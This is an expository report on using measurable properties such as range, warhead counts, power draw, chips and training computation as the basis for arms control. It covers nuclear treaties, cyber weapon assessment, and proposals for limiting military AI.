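# Measurable Properties of AI Systems as a Basis for Arms Control

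## How arms control uses measurable limits

In arms control, states limit weapons, their development or their use. They can do this through treaties, informal understandings or unilateral restraint, and the limits do not have to lead to disarmament. In *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) name three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war breaks out, and to save money on armaments. They say that even a ceiling above what two rivals currently own can count as arms control, because each side can then build up to a known level without making the other fear a hidden programme.

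Most well-known arms control agreements limit something that an inspector can count or measure, such as missiles, their range or kilograms of plutonium. Building an advanced AI system takes specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and a very large number of calculations, all of which can also be measured. The finished software seems harder to limit, because anyone can copy it without leaving an object to count. Whether states could base an agreement on chips, electricity or calculations is an open question. The older treaties are the place to start, because their drafters faced many of the same difficulties with warheads and rockets.

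Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It usually begins with a declaration, in which a party states what it holds or does. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declared their stocks, and the convention's inspectorate in The Hague supervised the destruction, visited plants and took samples. In 2023 the inspectorate reported that members had destroyed everything they had declared, eleven years after the latest extended deadline the convention allowed. That report would not cover a stockpile that nobody declared, so states also use national technical means, which are methods of monitoring other states remotely without their help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives photoreconnaissance satellites and electronic surveillance as examples.

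An agreement needs more verification when cheating is easier to hide. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from a Washington think tank, concludes that ordinary intelligence collection is sometimes enough, while weapons that a state can develop in secret may call for a formal regime. States resist such regimes with good reason, because the openness that would reassure a rival may also reveal where their own forces are weak. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification provisions, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001.

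### Location, number, trade and threshold values

*Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) draws on the German physicist Götz Neuneck to describe what arms control inspectors check. Established regimes combine some mixture of four restrictions: limits on where an item may be, how many a party may have, the value of some physical, chemical or biological property, and trade.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 limits nuclear weapons by location, which can be measured as a position on a chart. Its parties may not place these weapons on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone, and each party may check compliance by observing what the others do there.

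The most familiar limits are on the number of weapons. In New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia each accepted ceilings of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The two sides exchanged lists of their forces, and inspectors visited bases to check them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. But *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, included the view that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

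Trade controls deal with dual-use goods, which serve civilian and military purposes alike. The 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement share data on their trade in sensitive goods and run national export controls. Nuclear trade has a number attached. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may supply fissionable material to a state without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection. The agency works with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium the figure is 8 kilograms; for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors draw up a balance for each plant:

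material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the gap between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, since every weighing has an error. Inspectors check whether the gap is larger than these errors can explain. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

A threshold is the value of a measurable property at which a duty or prohibition begins. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 based its thresholds on missile range. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, together with the launchers.

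### Why the INF Treaty limited range

The negotiators limited missiles rather than the warheads that do the damage, because a warhead is small and easy to move, whereas a missile on its launcher is large. A missile's range also determines what it can hit. Intermediate-range missiles could reach targets across Europe within minutes, which left leaders little time to tell a false alarm from an attack. CNAS lists intermediate-range ballistic missiles among the weapons that states have tried to regulate because they make crises less stable. Separate negotiations covered intercontinental missiles, which have ranges above 5,500 kilometres.

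The same missile flies further with a lighter payload, so the treaty needed a rule for determining range. It defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest range to which its owner had tested it, and the range of a cruise missile as the distance it would cover in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. Tying range to flight tests was practical because each side could follow the other's tests with its own radars and listening posts.

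The treaty set its limit in kilometres of range, which an inspector at a missile base cannot see. Inspectors therefore needed another way to distinguish two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that it did not. Fujimoto and Benz describe the two as identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming from a missile and used the pattern to identify its type, with little disruption to the base. Measuring neutrons as a stand-in for range is legitimate, as it is for other pairs of quantities, but somebody has to show beforehand that the two are linked and that the other side cannot easily change one without the other.

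The treaty allowed no missiles inside the band, so a single SS-20 found after the deadline would have proved a breach, with no argument about totals. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. They later disputed the range of a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials accused Russia of testing it beyond 500 kilometres, and Russian officials put its range at 480. The United States also objected that the treaty did not bind China. Both states withdrew in 2019.

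### From a property to a working limit

Drafting a measurable limit involves choosing the property to limit, defining the unit and the counting rule, setting the threshold, measuring compliance, and revising the threshold.

The measured property has to correspond closely to the danger, and armed forces have to be able to accept the limit. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed to restrain submarine warfare, but the way navies used submarines made the rules hard to obey, and restraint broke down in wartime. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has lasted. CNAS credits this partly to its narrow scope, since armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people only temporarily.

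A counting rule is an agreed convention for what to count and how, so that two inspectors reach the same number. Under New START, each deployed missile counted as the number of warheads actually mounted on it, but each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. The bomber rule was plainly inaccurate, but it was workable because bombers were not normally kept loaded and inspectors could count aircraft without searching weapons stores. A figure both sides will agree on may be more useful than a precise measure of what matters.

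Arms control thresholds depend partly on physics and partly on bargaining. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium reflects what a first bomb might need, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads had to be negotiated because no similar calculation could produce it. CNAS finds that simple rules with an obvious stopping point, such as "no gas", hold better than intricate ones. The simplest limit is zero, but hospitals, banks and power companies also use AI, so a ban is hardly feasible and negotiators have to defend a number above zero.

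Measuring compliance brings in error, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows how much. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear weapon test with a yield above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side monitored the other with seismometers. The magnitude *m* of the tremor rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y*:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

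The value of *a* depends on the rock at the test site, and *b* is roughly 0.75. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 80 or 280. The two governments therefore agreed to exchange data on the geology of their sites and the yields of some past tests, for calibration. They also accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Even so, the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after a new protocol gave each side the right to take measurements at the other's test site.

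Revising a numerical limit is the task that treaty drafters have most often left to later diplomacy. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it, and New START expired. The problem is more acute for AI because nuclear weapons developed over decades, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, while the state of the art in AI may advance during a single negotiation. Reinhold and Reuter also leave open how thresholds should adjust to technical progress.

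### The AI terms a negotiator needs

A current AI model consists largely of weights, a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation that sets them. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, compares the output with a target and adjusts the weights. In later rounds, called reinforcement learning, it scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to raise the score. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. Training and inference both use AI chips, processors built for this arithmetic, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling the chips need. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act already attaches legal duties to the number of FLOP used in training.

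Reinhold and Reuter think that threshold values carry over to computing best of Neuneck's four restrictions. Ordinary computers are legal and everywhere, so having them is not evidence of a violation, though the amount a party uses them might be. Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful about AI. The nuclear methods they describe all rest on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against an objective standard, and they see no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens. The two positions are compatible. A party can physically measure chips and electricity, but a limit on either is useful only to the extent that it tracks the danger, as range did for the INF missiles.

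### The political setting in 2026

Demand for such limits grew in the second half of 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave an early count of signatures, which later reached 1,171. In September, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised a further exchange by the end of November. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*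 (2026), the US Treasury Secretary reported agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, a rule of conduct with no unit or threshold. Company leaders have come closer to numerical limits. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, while his own company adopted 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported. Instead of capping computing power, he would prefer to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but he proposed no values for those thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also favours capability thresholds and suggests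 basing them largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but gives no figure.

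## What can be measured about cyber tools

Researchers began looking for measurable limits on software well before the present debate about AI, because armed forces and intelligence agencies had begun to attack one another's computers. A cyber tool is software for breaking into a computer system to spy on it, disrupt it or damage the machinery it controls. Most cyber tools rely on an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw, in a program or device. The payload is the part of the tool that does the intended harm.

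### Why counting fails

Anyone with a copy of a malicious program can make another in seconds at almost no cost, so a limit of ten copies would not restrain anyone. An inspector who watched a party delete its last declared copy could not know whether another remained in a backup.

Limits on where cyber tools are stored also fail. A cloud service may split a file across several machines and move the pieces between countries, including countries outside the treaty. Reinhold and Reuter point out that a party can also hide software in what looks like free disk space, where only someone with the right program and password can find it. A search thorough enough to find such files would expose most of what a state keeps on its networks, and few governments would allow that.

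Dual use is a harder problem here than in nuclear or chemical arms control, where inspectors can check whether a plant holds more material or more specialised equipment than its civilian work requires. Armies, banks and universities all use the same computers and much of the same software. Inspectors also cannot separate tools for attack from tools for defence. Many organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weak points, and this work requires software built for breaking in, so finding such software on a military computer does not prove that it is meant for attack. Reinhold and Reuter allow a possible exception for custom-made software whose only purpose is attack, but they note that the great majority of attacks, including those by suspected state actors, have used off-the-shelf tools.

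Cyber tools also lose value when their owner reveals them. A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability that the public does not yet know about. After the first attack, defenders can study the code and repair the flaw, which is why Reinhold and Reuter call such a tool a "one-shot weapon". This undermines declarations, because an exploit declared in enough detail to check would soon be useless, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. Until the flaw was repaired, the other side could also use the exploit. EternalBlue, an exploit that belonged to the US National Security Agency, was reused in the NotPetya malware of 2017, which damaged industrial companies in the United States.

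*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023) offers a partial remedy, a cryptographic system that Reinhold designed with co-authors. Two rival states could use it to compare their secret stocks of vulnerabilities and find the ones they share without revealing the rest. Both could then give up the shared ones without either gaining an advantage over the other. This would reduce stockpiles without requiring the states to agree on their size, although a state could still leave its best exploits out of the comparison.

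### Examining the tool itself

Even if inspectors cannot count cyber tools, they might be able to identify which programs are weapons. Most definitions of a cyber weapon depend on the attacker's intention or the damage done, so they can be applied only after an attack. An official deciding whether a company may export a program needs to classify it before then. *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2021) presents a method for such officials.

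The model has 16 parameters, each a technical feature that an examiner can look for in code and documentation. Five concern production and storage, such as whether the developers tailored the code to one target and tested it in a dedicated facility. Three concern readiness for use, such as the ability to stay hidden in a network until needed. Three concern control during an attack, such as a "kill switch" that stops the program from spreading. The remaining five describe its effects, such as how much time a defender has to react. The examiner answers "yes", "no", "partially" or "unknown" for each, then uses the answers to place the program on seven broader indicators.

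Reinhold and Reuter tried the model on three well-documented pieces of malware, working from published technical reports and trying to use only information that an export authority could have had before the attack. They used a modified definition from the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under this definition, a cyber weapon is a tool with the technical capability to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

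| Indicator | Stuxnet | TRITON | Emotet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of propagation | Automatic spread until it reached its target | Probably installed by hand | Spread as widely as possible |
| Autonomy | Built-in rules, with some updates from outside | Manual operation | Automatic, with no steering of single machines |
| Controllability | Limited contact with its operators | Direct human control | No containment |
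| Required infrastructure | Could work without control servers | Control servers | A large network of infected computers |
| Quality of penetration | Several zero-day exploits | Exploit for one type of safety controller | Known vulnerabilities |
| Direct effect | Damage to centrifuges | Loss of a plant's safety system | A way in for other malware |
| Unintended effects | Payload ran only on the target | Operators could correct errors | Uncontrolled spread |

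Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, so the malware travelled on removable drives and visiting contractors' laptops. On each network it compared the industrial controllers with a built-in description of the Natanz equipment and released its payload only if they matched. An early version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges, and a later one changed the speed of their rotors. Reinhold and Reuter judged it a cyber weapon.

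They reached the same verdict on TRITON, discovered in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. TRITON could manipulate the safety system that responds when an industrial process becomes dangerous. Its operators probably installed it by hand, and the code fitted the configuration of one facility. The case is less clear than Stuxnet, because disabling a safety system harms nobody until something else goes wrong, so an attacker would also have had to disturb the industrial process.

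Emotet, first detected in 2014, spread through infected email attachments and by guessing passwords, and its operators sold access to the infected machines to other criminals. American authorities ranked it among the most costly and destructive malware of its time, and in one reported case it overheated hardware. Reinhold and Reuter, who compared it to vandalism, nevertheless decided that it was not a cyber weapon, because nobody had tailored it to a particular target or could control its effects on a single machine.

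The same parameter can bear on several indicators, so the published results contain 32 answers for each program. Stuxnet has 21 "yes" answers, 9 "partially" and 2 "unknown". TRITON has 26 "yes", 2 "partially", 2 "no" and 2 "unknown". Emotet has only 2 "yes", with 13 "partially", 15 "no" and 2 "unknown". The model deliberately produces no score, and using these totals as a threshold would be misleading because a "yes" does not always indicate greater danger. TRITON's two "no" answers mean that a defender would have had no time to react, which makes it more dangerous. A "yes" for a kill switch should make a program less dangerous.

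The answers also leave room for disagreement. For Stuxnet, human steering counts as "partially" present under two indicators and fully present under a third. The results table lists a kill switch for Stuxnet, but the accompanying notes describe it in one place as having no dedicated kill switch and in another as having a faulty one. If the model's own designers can give two answers about malware as closely studied as Stuxnet, inspectors from rival states will too, so the model does not amount to a counting rule.

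A larger difficulty is that careful targeting makes a program more likely to qualify as a weapon. NotPetya spread indiscriminately, so Reinhold and Reuter presume that it would fall outside the category, as Emotet does. Yet the American and British governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. Under a treaty based on this model, a state could escape the limit by building a cruder tool that harmed more bystanders.

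Three cases are too few to show how well the model works, especially since Reinhold and Reuter chose two likely weapons and one likely non-weapon in advance. They present the cases as illustrations and propose systematic tests and a weighted numerical version as future work. Even an improved model would suit export licensing better than a treaty between rivals. A company that wants a licence has to hand over technical documents, but a military cyber command has strong reasons to keep its code secret.

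### Measuring the infrastructure

The other approach leaves the software alone and measures the buildings and networks from which a state could develop or launch it. In *Verification in Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter list five parameters that inspectors can measure from outside a computer system, without altering it:

1. the power supply of a facility and its current consumption;
2. the capacity of its cooling systems and the heat it currently produces;
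3. the bandwidth of its network connections and the current flow of data;
4. the number of its links to outside networks and the most data these could carry;
5. the number of staff it needs for maintenance.

The first three each combine a capacity with a current value. A site that draws 2 megawatts from a 10-megawatt supply could grow fivefold without a new power connection. Power and heat measurements can also be checked against each other, since nearly all the electricity that computers consume turns into heat. Data centres already record most of these values for their own use, and a later section describes how modern instruments measure them. Counting a site's links to other networks shows how much traffic it could exchange with them, including traffic that a monitor on only one link would miss. The staffing figure is the roughest of the five, but it gives another indication of size that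 is difficult to disguise for long.

Reinhold and Reuter left processor speed and storage capacity off the list because an inspector would need direct access to every machine to measure them. The five parameters give only a rough idea of what a facility can do. They are most useful when tracked over time, because a sudden rise may reveal a new cyber unit or a major expansion. In 2013, analysts at the security company Mandiant used the growth of network capacity, among other evidence, to support their conclusion that a Chinese army unit was behind many intrusions into American companies.

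However, growth in capacity alone would not have identified the unit, because an expanding bank or film studio also needs more bandwidth. A limit on any of these values would also become outdated. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a facility limited to 10 kilowatts, which could do much more computing after several years because computers improve. If the work done per watt doubled every three years, the same 10 kilowatts would support eight times as much computation after nine years.

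To learn what a facility is doing, inspectors would have to look at its network traffic. Reinhold and Reuter propose monitoring three more things. The first is metadata, which records the sender, recipient, time and amount of data, but not the content. Inspectors can also detect connections to anonymisation services such as Tor, which hide the origin of traffic, although they cannot trace the traffic further. Finally, they can compare data passing through the network with public databases of known vulnerabilities to spot attempts to exploit one.

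This comparison would miss zero-day exploits, since no database contains them yet. Attackers can also disguise known exploits so that ordinary detection fails. Stored records help somewhat with zero-days, because inspectors can search them again once a flaw becomes public, but disclosure may take years. A study by the American research institute RAND, cited by Reinhold and Reuter, put the average life of a zero-day exploit at 6.9 years. Detecting a breach that late gives the other party little protection.

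The records would be sensitive in their own right, as they could reveal a state's intelligence work or its citizens' private communications. Reinhold and Reuter suggest storing only the part of an internet address that identifies the network, without the part that identifies the device. They would protect the logs against tampering with a chain of digital fingerprints:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the latest entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of everything before it, and *H* is a function that turns both into a new fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The owner could still recalculate the whole chain, so the other party would need to keep copies of some fingerprints. The chain also cannot show that a sensor recorded events accurately. Storing a fingerprint of the logging program makes it harder to swap the program unnoticed, but a party could still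 route traffic around the monitor.

These measurements don't require a definition of a weapon, and the coarser ones are far less intrusive than searching hard disks. However, none of the five size parameters closely tracks the danger. For example, doubling a site's power supply does not double the harm its hackers can do. Reinhold and Reuter describe some of the parameters as merely generic and leave their effectiveness to further research.

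### Export control by function

Governments have already agreed on one control for cyber tools, and it does not use any quantity. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group, added "intrusion software" to their list of sensitive goods. The term covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

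As Reinhold and Reuter observe, the definition depends on what the software can do, and takes little account of the damage it might cause or where it might be used. A definition by function still works when software is copied, because one copy needs a licence just as a thousand would. But defensive tools perform many of the same functions, so security researchers objected. Someone who discovers a vulnerability often writes an exploit to prove it exists, then sends the exploit to a manufacturer or colleague in another country. If that counts as an export, the researcher may have to wait for a licence while users remain exposed. American researchers and companies objected so strongly to a proposed US version of the rules in 2015 that their government went back to the other members to ask for changes. In 2017 the members exempted exchanges made to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber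 incidents.

Enforcement also varies because each member applies the list under its own law. Germany's export office, for example, generally approves sales to EU and NATO countries, but for other destinations it examines the buyer, the likely purpose and the political situation. In 2018 the European Parliament backed a proposal for common EU rules, including a provision that would let governments control items missing from any list. This provision would make the controls harder to evade, but it would also give officials more discretion and make the controls depend less on properties an inspector could measure.

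### Banning uses instead of tools

Such difficulties have led some researchers to look for rules about conduct. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter interviewed ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland in December 2021 and January 2022. They based their questions on the literature but left room for follow-ups. They then sorted passages from the anonymous transcripts into categories, 13 from the literature and 6 added as they read.

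More than half of the experts named the lack of a definition of "cyberweapon" as a central problem, and some rejected the word altogether. Interviewees discussed missing definitions and governments' unwillingness to accept limits much more often than other obstacles. Several thought that states were still exploring what cyber tools could do for them and would not give up a possible advantage to rivals who might cheat. One said that "simple, countable, measurable, clear, unambiguous verification" was probably out of reach.

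Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter concluded that limits on cyber tools, or on technology in cyberspace more generally, would not work. They favour prohibiting certain uses, since such a ban would remain valid as the tools change. One of their interviewees thought a realistic agreement would have the states with such capabilities decide together which targets are acceptable. The ban on chemical weapons is a partial model, because it depends on somebody's purpose in holding a chemical as well as on the chemical itself.

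A ban on uses still needs evidence, because the parties must be able to establish who carried out an attack. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter note that investigators now do this regularly, although about ten years earlier many specialists considered it a much larger problem, perhaps an insoluble one. Reinhold's dissertation also outlines a system that a state could use to show plausibly that it took no part in a particular attack. The parties would then use records of network traffic to check conduct, without limiting equipment.

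The interviews are better evidence of what specialists believed than of what is technically possible. Most of the ten interviewees had a background in political science, and none came from the Global South. No second researcher checked the sorting of the transcripts, and the authors compared the answers with literature that some interviewees had helped write. All the interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The conclusion is also in tension with the preference for threshold values that Reinhold and Reuter kept in the 2024 edition of *Verification in Cyberspace*. The experts objected to verification mainly because it would be intrusive, but a power meter outside a building is less intrusive than a search of the computers inside.

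Other researchers also prefer alternatives to counting weapons. In *The State of Cyber Arms Control*, Schulze (2020) reviewed proposals modelled on traditional treaties and considered an international vulnerabilities equities process as an alternative. Several governments use a national version to decide whether to report a newly found flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for their own use. ESMT Berlin (2024), the business school where Pleil works, publicised research in which she and her Darmstadt colleagues again named rapid technical progress, dual use, missing definitions and a lack of political will as the main obstacles.

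### How far AI differs from cyber tools

One expert in the interview study by Reinhold and colleagues contrasted cyber tools with chemical weapons. A military chemical programme may have to produce hundreds or thousands of tons of agent and fill munitions with it, which gives inspectors plenty to look for. On the cyber side, the expert said, "it could literally be one laptop".

Training a frontier AI model is closer to the chemical programme in this respect. A powerful laptop performing ten trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a size that leading developers have already exceeded. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need roughly 3,200 AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Those chips need space, power and cooling. Physical parameters are therefore more informative about AI training than about a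 hacking unit, since the number of chips and the electricity they use limit how much training a site can do.

The most destructive cyber tools take more than a laptop to develop. Reinhold and Reuter thought that the developers of Stuxnet and TRITON had probably tested them in dedicated facilities with copies of the industrial equipment, and TRITON's investigators inferred that a well-funded team had worked on it over a long period. But a few industrial controllers in a laboratory would not stand out in satellite images or electricity records. The scarce resource was knowledge of the target, which cannot be physically measured.

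On the AI side, the contrast applies only to training large models. An engineer could use a single workstation to train a small model that recognises vehicles in drone footage, and that model might matter more on a battlefield than a large language model. After training, people can copy the weights like any other file, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Large data centres are also dual-use, so inspectors cannot tell from size alone whether one is training a model for an army or recommending films. Physical measurements can therefore help limit who creates a frontier model, but they are much less useful for determining who has one or what they do with it. Reinhold's proposal for AI accordingly divides a system into components, so that negotiators can look for a measurable limit on each.

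## Which parts of an AI system could be limited

Reinhold made his proposal in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a 2022 book on military AI that he edited with Niklas Schörnig. He argued that inspectors could quantify features of an AI system's development, as they could with the infrastructure behind cyber tools. To find these features, he followed a system through seven steps, from data collection to use.

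### Seven steps and four components

Reinhold adapted the steps from *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019), a German think-tank report on how attackers can manipulate machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples. In Herpig's description, developers:

1. collect data;
2. prepare the data, for instance by labelling it and looking for biases;
3. choose a learning method and design a program for the purpose;
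4. train the program on the data;
5. improve it, for instance by adjusting its settings;
6. install it where it will work, such as in a car;
7. run it to make predictions, such as whether a road sign is a stop sign.

Some systems skip development steps. Herpig notes that certain learning methods don't need labeled data, and that a system designed for "online learning" can start operating without prior training.

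Reinhold then divided the system into four components: training data, "classifiers", the model and the effector, which is the part of a weapon system that produces the physical or destructive effect. Reinhold uses "classifier" to mean the representation of the training goal, which determines what the system learns to do. "Training goal" is a clearer name, because "classifier" normally means a program that sorts inputs into categories, and Herpig uses it for the program that developers train.

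A drone that attacks armoured vehicles has all four components. The training data are aerial photographs, and the labels marking which ones show an armoured vehicle specify the training goal. The model is the set of weights that training produces, and the effector is the explosive charge. A farmer's drone that finds and sprays diseased plants has the same components, but with different photographs and labels, and a tank of pesticide instead of the explosive charge.

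Reinhold's measures for training data would restrict the kind of data and the trade in it. Measures for the training goal would restrict what a system may be trained to do. For example, an agreement might prohibit training a system to select human beings as targets. Inspectors could check a model by retraining it from the declared data, or by giving it test inputs and comparing its answers with the declaration. States could limit the number, range and location of effectors, as they already do for weapons.

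Few of these measures limit a quantity. States could cap the amount of training data or the number of armed drones. But a ban on photographs of soldiers restricts only a kind of data, and an inspector who finds one such photograph among ten million others still has to decide what it proves. A ban on training for target selection restricts a purpose, and an export licence depends on the goods and the buyer. Such rules can be useful, as the Wassenaar controls are, but they don't set a number that inspectors could check against a measurement.

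Reinhold also left computation out of his components, although training is one of his seven steps. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) had already suggested regulating AI chips, the technology for making them or the cloud infrastructure that supports them. They thought export controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce. CNTR (2025), a German research cluster on arms control, warns of conflicts over the resources needed to make chips. Reinhold later came closer to this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), which links demand for AI to geopolitical tensions over the microprocessor industry.

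### Whether AI code can be counted

Another chapter in the 2022 book seems to contradict Reinhold's premise. In *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Reinhold and Reuter (2022) describe AI algorithms as computer code and therefore "immune to any kind of countability". They see few parameters that inspectors could compare with a threshold. They conclude that nobody can classify AI systems by capacity and performance, or distinguish a military system from a civilian one without relying on its declared purpose. The revised version, *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024), repeats the claim.

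The two chapters can be reconciled because the objection concerns the finished program, while Reinhold's proposal mostly concerns how it is produced. Just after raising the objection, Reinhold and Reuter say that an AI system's performance depends largely on its training. They ask whether states could regulate the trade in training data, and refer readers to Reinhold's chapter for a fuller assessment. The 2024 version includes the same question but no longer refers to that chapter.

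However, training data are also files, and Reinhold and Reuter themselves say that effortless copying makes it hard to control the spread of both training data and finished AI applications. Chips and electricity are the parts of production that cannot be copied so easily, but they are not among Reinhold's four components.

Officials can limit a measurable property of a program's design, even though they have no hope of counting its copies. In the 1990s, as Persi Paoli and colleagues recall, American exporters needed a licence for encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Forty bits allow 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer testing a billion a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. The limit applied no matter how many copies of a program existed. The US government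 lifted most of the restrictions in 2000 because online commerce needed stronger encryption.

Running copies of a model are also easier to count than stored ones, because each takes up memory on AI chips. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte of memory, which takes at least 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. An inspector who knew how many chips a data centre had could estimate the largest number of copies it could run at once, even without knowing how many stored copies its owner had hidden.

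### Four obstacles to an agreement

Reinhold names four obstacles: dual use, unequal ownership of the technology, hidden non-compliance and low perceived danger. The farmer's drone is an example of dual use. According to CNAS, sceptics of AI arms control expect AI to be exceptionally hard to control because civilians develop it for general purposes. A cap on training data or computing power low enough to restrain an army could also hold back medical research.

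Unequal ownership gives states different reasons to refuse a cap. The leaders would give up an advantage, while the others might suspect that the cap was meant to keep them behind. For autonomous weapons, AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, recommends following the Oslo process, which led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A coalition of willing states would set a goal and a deadline and decide by vote, without waiting for the main military powers. The standard would not bind those powers at first, but it might spread. This approach is less promising for a limit on large-scale training, since a coalition without the United States and China would have few of the largest data centres to measure.

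The remaining two obstacles are connected, because states accept inspections when they fear what a rival might be hiding. AMC Insights found that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had "everything to lose from undetected cheating" and no other way to detect it. A government that sees military AI as a modest improvement in logistics will not open its data centres to a rival. The appeals and talks of 2026 have not yet produced a measurable limit, but they suggest that perceptions of the danger are changing.

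### What general-purpose models changed

Reinhold's components suit a system built for one task, such as spotting vehicles, but the leading developers now build general-purpose models that write text, analyse images and produce software. These developers start with pretraining, a very large training run in which the model learns to predict text and other data, and then train the model further with reinforcement learning. Many customers then use the same model for different purposes.

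Often the customer also completes the training. Reinhold and colleagues describe a growing market in which suppliers sell or rent out pretrained models together with the computers, network connections and power to run them. The customer then adapts the model with its own data, which may be sensitive. An army's adaptation of a model may be too small to leave the kind of physical evidence that a supplier's much larger pretraining run leaves.

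Heim and Koessler (2024) found in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model, usually took about 1 per cent of the computation used in pretraining. The highest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. One per cent of a 10²⁵-FLOP run is 10²³ FLOP, which a hundred AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish in 29 days. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the 2024 shares no longer describe leading models, but adapting one for a single military task can still take little computation.

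The purpose of an AI system has become harder to establish because models are pretrained to predict the next piece of text, whether they will later draft letters or plan air strikes. Restricting kinds of data is similarly difficult because a large collection of web pages contains chemistry lessons and military manuals as well as recipes.

Anyone with access to the tasks used in a model's reinforcement learning can see what the model is being trained to do. Thousands of tasks about breaking into computer networks would show that the developers wanted the model to be good at hacking. But companies guard these tasks closely, and a developer of defensive software might use many of the same ones.

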